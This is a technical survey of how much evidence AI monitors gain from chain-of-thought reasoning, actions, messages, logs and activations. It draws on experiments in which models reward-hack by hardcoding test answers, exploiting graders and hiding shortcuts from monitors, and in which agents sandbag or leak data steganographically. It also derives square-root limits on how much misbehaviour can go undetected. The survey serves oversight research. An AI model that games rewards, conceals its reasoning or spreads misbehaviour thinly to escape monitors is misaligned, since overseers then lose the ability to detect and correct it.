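Anwar and colleagues describe monitoring with four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the model's reasoning, O is its output and Y is the attribute the monitor is trying to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The model reads X, writes Z, then produces O from both. Y depends only on X and O. The monitor guesses Y from X and Z.

How much can Z improve the guess? The √(2I) limit mentioned earlier comes from comparing an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt:

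1. The best guess is always the most probable value of Y. With the reasoning, its chance of being right is the largest probability in p(Y | x, z). Without the reasoning, it is the largest probability in p(Y | x). The gap between these two maxima cannot exceed the summed absolute difference between the two distributions.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, that summed difference is at most √(2D), where D is the relative entropy between the two distributions in nats.
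3. Average over all prompts and chains of thought. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.
4. The average of D is, by definition, the mutual information between Y and Z given X.

Therefore

accuracy gained ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

In the earlier example, 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) of mutual information allowed a gain of at most 20 percentage points.

The first step of the proof is looser than necessary by a factor of two. The gap between the maxima cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is half the summed difference, so the bound can be tightened to √(I/2). Under the tighter bound, 0.02 nats can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. This is nearly the best possible bound, since raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes at least 0.0201 nats when half of all outputs involve cheating.

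Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If half of all outputs cheat, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore requires more than three times as much additional information as raising it from 50% to 70%.

In this framework, a perfect judge of outputs would not need the reasoning, because the prompt and output already determine everything there is to know about Y. Real monitors are imperfect, and for them a sentence such as "let's just hardcode the answers" may be much easier to interpret than the program that follows it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, found that in practical settings, monitors given the chain of thought outperformed monitors given only the actions.

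### Informative reasoning can omit the cheat

The reasoning is connected to Y only through the output, so if it carries no information about the output, it carries none about Y. Monitoring therefore requires the reasoning and the output to share some information, but by the chain rule above, this isn't sufficient.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a maths grader that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. One problem was to find the smallest positive integer with a certain property. The model correctly worked out 285714 in its reasoning, then answered −285714. The reasoning let a reader predict every digit of the output but gave no sign that the model would cheat by adding a minus sign.

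Reasoning tends to be most useful for judging attributes that the model settles while planning. For instance, a chain of thought may describe a correct recursive algorithm, but a coding choice the model makes afterwards determines whether the program crashes.

### Two sources of monitor error

A real monitor falls short of the ideal one by at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far the probabilities the real monitor assigns to Y are from the correct ones. Anwar and colleagues show that ε is no larger than the sum of two errors, which they call the information gap and the elicitation error.

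The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. In an arithmetic experiment, some models wrote mistakes into their reasoning but ignored them when answering. The monitor predicted a wrong answer because it treated the mistakes as part of the calculation.

The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges the attribute even when it is given the output. A vague definition of cheating or a monitor's limited ability can cause it. As a monitor for the maths task, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 53.1% of the honest solutions in a test set. A prompt that spelled out what counted as cheating cut this to 13.4% on the same examples.

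Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are poor at reasoning in code that others can't read. If a model did reason that way, its best monitor might be the model itself. It would have no information gap, because the monitor and the agent would get from reasoning to outputs in the same way. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. There would still be elicitation error, which would be large if the model gave false verdicts on its own conduct.

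### Training a model to keep its reasoning informative

Since monitoring requires shared information between reasoning and output, Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding models for increasing it. They built three training environments, each with a planted shortcut:

- **Python:** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved short programming problems. It could see two of the three tests for each problem and earned its reward by passing those two, so it could simply write in the expected answers. The researchers first fine-tuned it on some cheating code to make sure that it would find the shortcut.
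- **Maths:** The same model answered hard questions for the grader that accepted negative numbers. Its instructions hinted that negative answers earned more.
- **Lean:** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earned its reward if the translation compiled, even if the translation was trivial and had lost the original meaning.

The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. In some runs, the monitored model earned an extra reward when the monitor judged it honest, which created an incentive to mislead the monitor.

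To compute the mutual-information reward, the model answers each prompt 16 times, each time with a new chain of thought. Without needing labels for which outputs cheat, the reward compares how probable each output is given its own chain with how probable it is on average across all 16. The score is high when the output follows from its own reasoning in particular.

The baseline, called the oracle reward, does need those labels. It rewards the model whenever the monitor reaches the correct verdict. The results below are averages over the last 100 steps of training, rounded to whole percentages.

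| Reward | Python: monitor accuracy | Python: shortcuts | Maths: monitor accuracy | Maths: shortcuts | Lean: monitor accuracy | Lean: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92% | 96% | 32% | 99% | 16% | 85% |
| Task + monitor approval | 28% | 72% | 6% | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| Task + monitor approval + mutual information | 89% | 12% | 94% | 1% | 51% | 26% |
| Task + monitor approval + oracle | 94% | 5% | 94% | 1% | 81% | 6% |

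The top row shows that reasoning can become misleading with no pressure on it. The task reward alone gave the model nothing to gain by fooling the monitor, but in maths and Lean it still learned to write reasoning that looked genuine before taking the shortcut. Almost every maths output was a cheat by then, so the monitor's 32% accuracy means it caught about a third of them. In Python, however, the model usually admitted what it was doing. In a repeat of the Lean experiment with another model, Gemma-4-12B, the monitor ended up catching at most a fifth of the shortcuts.

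Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made matters worse in all three environments. In maths, the monitor then caught at most 7% of the shortcuts.

Adding the mutual-information reward sharply reduced cheating and raised the share of outputs that truly solved the task from 25% to 71% in Python, from 1% to 19% in maths and from 1% to 23% in Lean. The shares were higher with the oracle reward, at 79%, 26% and 32%.

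The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the reasoning became more revealing. With the mutual-information reward, only about 1% of maths outputs cheated, so a monitor that cleared every output would have been about 99% accurate, while the actual monitor was 94% accurate. In Python, clearing every output would have been 88% accurate, and the monitor was 89% accurate. To calculate how many bits of evidence a remaining cheat provided, we would need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. In tests on a smaller model without pressure from the monitor, the mutual-information reward generally lowered the miss rate but raised the false-alarm rate.

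Anwar and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, score how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. With monitor approval alone as the reward, the score was 1.7 in Python and 1.0 in Lean. The mutual-information reward raised these scores to 2.6 and 2.5. But completeness is a poor guide to honesty, since maths reasoning written to win the monitor's approval scored 3.3 while concealing nearly every cheat.

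A model might also inflate the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of the reasoning chains contained the complete output, apparently because the model was drafting its translation there. Deleting copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any environment. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked and how to exploit it. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit it in 1.1% of the model's answers.

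Coded reasoning is a more serious weakness, because the reward depends on whether the model can use its own reasoning, not on whether anyone else can read it. In the arithmetic experiment, the run with the highest mutual-information estimate produced reasoning that the monitor could not follow. That model also failed at the arithmetic, so the code did little to help it.

### Google's accidental penalty

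Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. According to the passage from that report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and "not part of any production model", so its figures do not describe Argon's own training.

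During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

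We can convert this into bits by assuming that honest solutions mention shortcuts 1% of the time, a figure that Google does not give. A mention would then provide 6.5 bits of evidence of cheating at the start of training and 6.0 at the end. The evidence of honesty from silence would fall much more, from 3.1 bits to 1.4, because silent cheating has become common. The average evidence per shortcut would fall from 5.4 bits to 3.3, so a monitor would need about 1.6 times as many shortcuts to reach the same level of certainty.

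### Do hard tasks force reasoning into the open?

One reason for optimism is that a model may be unable to do difficult work without writing its reasoning down. If it needs the chain of thought to reach its answer, hiding that reasoning should make its answers less accurate. In a Google DeepMind experiment, models struggled to conceal reasoning that a task required. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, replicated the experiment with Claude and GPT-4o models.

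In Anwar and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a model also became less accurate when it hid its reasoning. The model, which had 3 billion parameters, could solve the equations almost perfectly when it showed its working. When the researchers rewarded it for making the monitor expect a wrong answer, it left out steps and its accuracy fell to about 60%. But a model with 7 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost every time without a similar loss of accuracy. A more capable model may therefore be able to leave out steps that a weaker one has to write down for the same task.

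The other difficulty is that a model may need to reason to do a task but not to misbehave, so its reasoning may not reveal the misbehaviour. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly benefited from reasoning on the maths questions. Given four attempts at each, it solved 34% with a chain of thought and 16% without. Reasoning made little difference in Python, where the figures were 81% and 77%. Yet with the task reward alone, the maths reasoning revealed less than the Python reasoning, because the model didn't need to reason to add a minus sign.

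The argument from necessity is therefore strongest for misbehaviour that itself requires extended planning. It gives little assurance of detecting a small change made at the end of otherwise honest work.

### Testing whether new models remain monitorable

Because openness isn't guaranteed, developers have begun to measure it. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three types of test, which measure whether a monitor can detect the effect of an intervention on the model's behaviour, the process the model used to reach its answer, or a property of the outcome. Anwar and colleagues' framework fits the last type best, because it assumes that the attribute depends on the output. OpenAI's tests identified simple models that the researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning.

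OpenAI has since released datasets and code for these tests and promised to publish results for its future frontier reasoning models. It also aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that such measurements could help determine how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, were worse than those for earlier OpenAI models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, the safety document published with it, as reporting a decrease in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains. The tests measured recall, the share of misbehaviour caught by a monitor that sees only the inputs and the reasoning. TNW (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade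 oversight. OpenAI calls this problem an open research priority.

A model that can control its written reasoning could also do well on these tests without being easy to monitor in use. OpenAI warns that evaluations could overestimate monitorability if agents learn to reshape their reasoning when they detect monitoring. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

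## How much do actions, logs, timing and internal signals add?

When an agent's written reasoning is missing or misleading, a monitor has to rely on the agent's actions, the logs of the systems around it and the model's internal activity. Published detection and false-alarm rates let us compare these signals in bits, since an alarm supplies log₂ (detection rate / false-alarm rate) bits. The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so an alarm supplies at most log₂ (1 / false-alarm rate) bits. METR, for instance, set its monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs, so one flag supplies at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

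### Tool calls and outputs

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues tested monitors that read user messages, tool calls and outputs but not the agent's reasoning (*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, 2026). They collected 7,500 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In half of the runs the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful, such as adding a backdoor to a cloud system, and automated checks confirmed that it had succeeded. The monitors gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

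The researchers report the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Two of their selected monitors scored 85.3% and 86.6%, where random guessing would score 10%. Detection usually rises quickly and then levels off as the permitted false-alarm rate increases, so at the midpoint of 10% it should be at least as high as the average. An alarm at that setting would supply between log₂ 8.53 and log₂ 10, or 3.1 to 3.3 bits, of evidence about the run as a whole. The absence of an alarm would supply at least 2.6 bits in the agent's favour.

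The amount of evidence provided by a monitor's silence varies much more across settings than the amount provided by an alarm. With Kimi K2.6 as the monitor and the best of 15 prompts, average detection was 99% on Linux command-line tasks but 75% on tasks that gave the agent access to code governing its own operation or evaluation. If we treat these as the detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm provides 3.3 bits of evidence for misbehaviour in the first setting and 2.9 in the second, while silence provides 7.0 and 1.8 bits against it.

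The form of the verdict also affects detection. In a preliminary test on synthetic runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average detection rate was 27% when it could answer only yes or no, and 91% when it gave a score from 1 to 10. The data-processing inequality predicts a loss of this kind.

Neither heavier prompt optimisation nor fine-tuning brought much further improvement. Even a monitor tuned on runs from the test environments averaged only 81%. Storf and colleagues suspect that monitoring from actions alone is more broadly limited. Their experiments can't establish whether the actions contain little more evidence or these monitors fail to extract more of what is there.

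Anthropic uses an action monitor in its coding tool, Claude Code, to allow or block each action before it runs. The monitor receives only user messages and tool calls. A fast filter checks every action, and a slower reasoning stage reviews the ones the filter flags. The website gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own test results, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 253 actions.

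| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Evidence from an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test, filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | log₂ 11.0 = 3.5 bits |
| Anthropic's test, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | log₂ 208 = 7.7 bits |
| Stress test, both stages | 19.0% | 19.8% | log₂ 0.96 = −0.06 bits |

In Anthropic's test, the slower stage made the monitor miss more bad actions but doubled the average evidence per bad action, from 3.0 bits to 6.0. The detection rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In the stress test, which varied how risky and far-reaching the actions were, an alarm provided no evidence. The same monitor can therefore supply nearly eight bits on one set of actions and none on another. Both tests covered agents that exceeded their authority but did not try to hide it.

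Some published scores can't be converted into bits. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes action-only monitors' performance as "middling", using a score that multiplies the detection rate by the share of proper behaviour that the monitor correctly passes. A score of 0.5 could mean 50% detection with no false alarms, which would make an alarm conclusive, or 100% detection with a 50% false-alarm rate, which would make an alarm worth one bit.

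### Messages to other agents

An agent's messages can leak private information while still serving their purpose. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model read incident records and wrote short messages that directed each incident to one of 16 destinations. In the leaking version, one private bit from the record also influenced which message the model sent.

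A monitor using knowledge of how the leak worked flagged 8.30% of leaking messages and 4.00% of honest ones, so an alarm supplied log₂(8.30/4.00), or about 1.1 bits of evidence. When it scored 16 messages together, it flagged 56.25% of leaking sets and 1.56% of honest sets, so an alarm supplied log₂(56.25/1.56), or about 5.2 bits. The 1.56% is a rough estimate because it comes from one false alarm in 64 honest sets. Three monitors that checked single messages for generic oddities supplied less than 0.1 bits per alarm.

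Combining the message scores before reaching a verdict preserved evidence that separate verdicts would have lost. The verdict on one leaking message provides 0.027 bits of evidence, averaged over whether or not it raises an alarm, so 16 independent verdicts would total 0.43 bits. A single verdict on a set of 16 provides 2.4 bits, or 0.15 per message.

### System logs and timing

Neither Storf and colleagues nor Pandey and colleagues tested system logs or timing separately, so their results give no figure for either. Such a figure could be calculated by comparing how often a signal appears in bad runs and in proper ones. For example, if a log recorded a connection to an unapproved server in 20% of bad runs and 0.01% of proper ones, that entry would supply log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits.

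For timing, suppose that an honest agent's steps take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that a hidden task adds 1 second to each. If the times follow bell curves of equal width, the average evidence per step is

(1/2)² / (2 ln 2) = 0.18 bits

At that rate, the monitor would need about 55 steps to collect 10 bits of evidence. If a busy server doubled the standard deviation, the evidence per step would fall to a quarter and the monitor would need about 220 steps. These inputs are invented, and a real estimate would need timing data from honest and misbehaving agents doing the same work on the same machines.

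### Token probabilities and activations

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some providers let users see the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to detect when a provider has changed a model. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, each test compared the averages of two groups of 10 replies, using 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens in total.

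Across 290 altered versions of five models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. It doesn't give a pair of error rates, but it does imply a minimum amount of evidence. Pandey and colleagues use the inequality

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance. An AUC of 0.915 requires a TV of at least 0.588, and by Pinsker's inequality that takes at least 2 × 0.588² / ln 2, or 1.0 bits per test. Dividing by the 20 output tokens gives at least 0.05 bits per token. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the estimate would be higher, at 2.7 bits per test.

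Activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token, can supply much more information. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to catch a provider that secretly serves a quantised model, one whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. Detection took about 300 tokens when the test compared the output tokens with those of a trusted copy run from the same random seed, but as few as two when it compared compressed "fingerprints" of the activations.

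Both methods reached an AUC above 0.999. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that implies a detection rate of at least 90%, and so average evidence of at least

0.9 × log₂ (0.90/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.10/0.99) = 5.5 bits

This is 0.018 bits per token when spread over 300 tokens, and 2.8 bits per token, about 150 times as much, when spread over two. The gap arises because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and a matching token provides little evidence about the computation behind it. The activations differ measurably even when the tokens match.

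Log-probability tracking and DiFR test whether the expected model is running, but they don't detect intent. An agent that misbehaves with its original weights would pass both tests, while a harmlessly updated model could fail. To measure what activations reveal about misbehaviour, researchers would need to compare honest and misbehaving runs of the same model.

The table puts the measured signals on a common scale by averaging over both outcomes, alarm and no alarm. The first row assumes the 10% false-alarm setting used above.

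| Signal | What the test detects | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions over a whole run (Storf and colleagues) | Secret harmful tasks | About 2.3 bits per run |
| Single actions (Anthropic's own test) | Actions beyond the agent's instructions | 6.0 bits per action |
| Messages in sets of 16 (Pandey and colleagues) | A known kind of leak | 0.15 bits per message |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | A changed model | At least 0.05 bits per output token |
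| Output tokens compared with a trusted copy (Karvonen and colleagues) | A quantised model | At least 0.018 bits per token |
| Activation fingerprints (Karvonen and colleagues) | A quantised model | At least 2.8 bits per token |

### When a second monitor helps

If the signals overlap, adding up rows from such a table counts the shared information more than once. By the chain rule, a second monitor adds only the conditional mutual information I(M; Y | X), which is the information its verdict Y provides about misbehaviour M once the first monitor's verdict X is known.

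Suppose one run in 100 involves misbehaviour, and each of two monitors has an 85% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. An alarm from either monitor adds 3.1 bits of evidence of misbehaviour, and silence subtracts 2.6. If the monitors' errors are independent, one verdict doesn't help predict the other among runs with misbehaviour or among runs without it. If the monitors share all their errors, their verdicts always match.

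| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 6.2 bits; 42% chance of misbehaviour | 3.1 bits; 7.9% chance |
| Only one raises an alarm | 0.5 bits; 1.4% chance | Cannot happen |
| Neither raises an alarm | −5.2 bits; 0.03% chance | −2.6 bits; 0.17% chance |
| Mutual information from the first monitor | 0.022 bits | 0.022 bits |
| Added by the second monitor | 0.020 bits | 0 bits |

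Misbehaviour is so rare here that there are only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it before any monitoring. One monitor removes 27% of that uncertainty, and two independent monitors remove 52%. If both monitors always make the same errors, the second adds nothing, and an operator who treated its alarm as independent evidence would put the chance of misbehaviour at 42% when it is actually 7.9%.

In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, telling the monitor the correct destination of every incident did not change its detection rate, because nearly every message already stated the destination. Giving a monitor the private bit raised detection over 16 messages from 56% to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%.

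*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a general theory of when another observer can help. Each observer partitions the possible situations into cells and can't distinguish between situations in the same cell. Combining observers leaves two situations indistinguishable only if every observer puts them in the same cell. Mahran proves that a new observer adds something exactly when it separates at least one pair of situations that no existing observer separates.

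A second monitor must meet this condition to supply new evidence of misbehaviour, but meeting it isn't enough. A monitor that identifies which programming language an agent used separates new cases, yet may reveal nothing about whether the agent is honest. The theory also doesn't measure how reliably a monitor reports what it can distinguish. Mahran argues that repeated samples from one judge add nothing to its partition, so they can't remove its blind spots. They can still reduce random error in its verdicts. When Storf and colleagues averaged five yes-or-no answers from the same model, average detection rose from 27% to 50%.

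System logs can be valuable in combination with other evidence because an agent may be unable to alter them. Mahran considers an agent that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, while the others remain accurate. If the evaluator checks that all the channels are consistent, the agent can pass off one situation as another only when every channel outside its control is the same in both. For example, if a log records where files went but not what they contained, the agent could lie about the contents, but lying about the destination would contradict the log. This guarantee fails if the evaluator doesn't compare the channels or the agent can tamper with the log.

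The same reasoning applies to tools that read activations. If a tool gives different readings for two inputs, that proves the model represents them differently. But a tool that discards some of what it reads can give identical readings for inputs that the model represents differently.

### The limit set by exact imitation

If two agents behave identically, observing their behaviour supplies zero bits for telling them apart, and adding more monitors of the same behaviour doesn't help. Mahran shows that an agent can in principle imitate any other agent that makes only distinctions it also makes, although a real agent may not be able to.

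An agent that acted exactly like an honest one would do no harm at the time. The result matters most when an agent behaves well only during a test, or when the harm lies in something the monitor can't see. Pandey and colleagues built a sender of the second kind, which leaked the private bit in 97.7% of rounds while keeping the distribution of its messages almost unchanged. Over 16 messages, the AUC of their best monitor without the private bit fell from 0.972 to 0.540. A monitor with the private bit still detected the leak perfectly.

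Changing a model can reveal misbehaviour that observation alone misses. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that had been told to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability.

### Training agents to report themselves

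Training can also make an agent's misbehaviour leave more evidence. Developers can fine-tune an agent to call a reporting tool whenever it acts on a hidden task. In tests, this self-reporting left much less misbehaviour undetected than a separate monitor did, including in environments not used in training.

If an agent reported 80% of its misbehaviour and made a false report in 0.1% of proper runs, a report would supply log₂(0.8/0.001) ≈ 9.6 bits of evidence. Showing that false reports are this rare takes a lot of data. A test of 300 proper runs with no false reports would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, which supports 6.3 bits.

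OpenAI has studied a related method in which models learn to confess when they haven't followed their instructions. The models confessed less often when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally. This is encouraging because covert misbehaviour is intentional. But an agent that strategically conceals its conduct may also withhold its reports, and Mahran proves that there are some false claims of inability that no behavioural test can refute. An absence of reports is therefore evidence of good behaviour only if the training still works on that agent.

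Self-reports may still add evidence to an action monitor's verdicts, because they draw on the agent's information about its own purpose. The agent may be able to identify a routine-looking action as part of a hidden task, so self-reports and the monitor may miss different cases.

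## How much misbehaviour can be spread thinly without being noticed?

The example monitor gains 3.0 bits from each bad action, but only because the agent in that example misbehaves at every step. If an agent behaves properly 99% of the time, the monitor gains much less than a hundredth as much information per action, on average. Under the stated conditions of the square-root law, the number of bad actions that escape detection can grow no faster than the square root of the total number of actions.

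### Why diluted misbehaviour leaves so little evidence

Suppose that each action is bad with probability ε, independently of the others. Observations of bad actions follow P, and all other observations follow the baseline Q. The monitor can't tell in advance which actions are bad, so it has to compare Q with the mixture (1 − ε)Q + εP. The likelihood ratio of an observation x is then

1 + ε r(x), where r(x) = P(x)/Q(x) − 1

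The average evidence per action follows in four steps:

1. For an honest agent, r averages zero, because the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. Statisticians call the average of r² the chi-squared distance, χ² = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x).
2. When ε is small, the evidence in nats, ln(1 + εr), is close to εr − ε²r²/2. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)
3. The misbehaving agent produces observations with a high r slightly more often than an honest one does, so its average of εr is ε²χ² instead of zero.
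4. The average of ε²r²/2 is about ε²χ²/2. Subtracting it from ε²χ² leaves

evidence per action ≈ ε²χ²/2 nats

One factor of ε appears because bad actions are rare, and the other because each suspicious observation is weaker evidence, since it could easily have come from a proper action.

When 1% of actions are bad, the example monitor flags 1.59% of the agent's actions, compared with 1% when none are bad. An alarm then provides 0.7 bits of evidence and the average action provides 0.0022 bits, compared with 5.9 and 3.0 bits when every action is bad. The average has fallen to about 1/1,400 of its earlier value. If only 0.5% of actions are bad, it falls to 0.0006 bits.

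Over n independent actions, the evidence adds up to nε²χ²/2. If the agent has an evidence budget of δ nats, the expected number of bad actions, nε, can be at most

√(2δn / χ²)

With a chi-squared distance of 1 and a budget of 0.1 nat (0.14 bits), an agent can hide about 45 bad actions among 10,000, and about 450 among a million. With a hundred times as many actions in total, it can hide only ten times as many bad ones, so their share must fall from 0.45% to 0.045%.

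The square root comes from random variation, which coin flips can illustrate. The chi-squared distance between a fair coin and one that always lands heads is 1. In 10,000 fair flips, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. Forcing 45 of the flips to land heads raises the expected count by about 22, which is well within the normal variation. In a million flips, the normal variation is about 500, ten times as large, so ten times as many forced heads can go unnoticed.

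Better monitors lower the limit on how many bad actions can go unnoticed. The example monitor's verdicts have a chi-squared distance of 35, which lowers the limit from 45 bad actions to 7.5, and from 450 to 75. Catching every bad action would lower the 7.5 to 4.5, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would lower it to 2.4.

### How likely the best monitor is to catch the agent

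If an agent stays within a budget of 0.1 nat, then by the data-processing inequality a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch it at most about 8% of the time, even if the monitor studies all the agent's actions together.

Tahmasbi and Bloch (2017), in *First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication*, calculated sharper limits for long sequences. They expressed detectability in three ways: as relative entropy, as total variation distance and as the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. All three limits grow with √n, but the constants differ. When the false-alarm rate is α and the detection rate is d, their constant implies a limit of

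[z(α) − z(d)] × √(n / χ²)

bad actions, where z(p) is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. The table applies this to a chi-squared distance of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Best possible detection rate | Bad actions among 10,000 | Bad actions among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45 | 450 |
| 10% | 104 | 1,045 |
| 50% | 233 | 2,326 |
| 95% | 397 | 3,971 |

Detection goes gradually from unlikely to almost certain as the number of bad actions rises about ninefold.

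The limit also depends on how much activity the monitor judges together. Suppose an agent performs a million actions in 100 sessions of 10,000. If the monitor assesses each session separately, the agent can take 45 bad actions per session, or about 4,500 in total, while staying within a budget of 0.1 nats per session. A monitor that combines evidence from all the sessions has 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. This is more than the 10 bits needed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the monitor can catch misbehaviour that it would miss in any single session.

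### From hidden messages to covert radio

The law comes from steganography, where a sender typically hides a message by slightly altering a "cover", such as an image. After experiments in 2004, the Oxford computer scientist Andrew Ker suspected that the amount one can safely hide grows more slowly than the size of the cover. He conjectured in 2005 that it grows as the square root, and proved a first version in 2006. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, he considered a detector that combines evidence from many covers, and found that the amount one can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of covers.

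Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simple version of the theorem. The cover consists of n independent bits, and hiding a message of size m changes how often the affected bits equal 1. There are two cases:

- If m grows faster than √n, a detector can become as accurate as one likes. It only has to count the ones.
- If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

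When m stays proportional to √n, the constant of proportionality determines how well the best detector can do. Ker relates this constant to Fisher information, which measures how much a distribution changes when a parameter changes slightly. If the parameter is ε, the Fisher information at ε = 0 is the chi-squared distance. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) showed that Fisher information fully describes security when the sender alters each element of the cover independently.

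Neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers that form a stationary Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before it. The extended proof still requires the changes to be independent of each other. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on three real steganography methods, and Ker reports that the detectors of the time performed in line with it.

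The law is much better at predicting how capacity grows with image size than at predicting the capacity of a given image. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), practitioners can't use the law as it stands, because a uniform image can hide much less data than a richly textured one of the same size.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar result for radio. A sender's faint signal reaches both the intended receiver and a "warden", each through random noise, and the warden tries to tell whether there is any signal. If the warden guesses blindly, its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 1. The sender can transmit on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping that sum as close to 1 as desired. If the message grows faster than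 √n, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect it or the receiver can't read it reliably.

Here the signal is always present but weak, whereas the agent above misbehaves only occasionally. The mathematics is the same, because relative entropy grows with the square of the signal's power just as it grows with the square of ε. An agent that makes many slight deviations instead of a few large ones therefore still faces the square-root limit.

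Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, treated channels with a finite set of symbols, one of which means "silence". He proved upper and lower bounds on the evidence per symbol that both approach ε²χ²/2 as ε shrinks. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, found the exact constants for the maximum message length. With two symbols, this maximum is the permitted number of non-silent symbols, √(2δn/χ²), multiplied by the information each one gives the receiver. For a channel with Gaussian noise, where receiver and warden see the same output, the maximum is √(nδ) nats whatever the noise level. With a budget δ of 0.1 nat, 10,000 channel uses can carry about 32 nats, or 46 bits.

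In steganography, √n altered symbols can carry somewhat more, on the order of √n log n bits. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the extra log n factor to the lack of noise between sender and receiver.

The pattern must also be secret. Ker notes that the law holds only if the secret key is at least proportional to the size of the message, since anyone who knows where to look can ignore the rest of the cover. Bloch showed that a key on the order of √n bits is enough for a radio sender, and that no key is needed if the receiver's channel is sufficiently better than the warden's.

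### What if the monitor knows more about the situation?

A monitor usually has context, such as the agent's task and the normal state of the systems it uses. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, July 2026) analyses a monitor, or warden, with every advantage of this kind. A sender hides a weak signal beneath public transmissions. The warden, which knows the protocol, the timing and the calibration data, subtracts its best estimate of the public transmissions and tests what remains.

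The square root survives. The maximum message is

[σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)] × √(δn) bits

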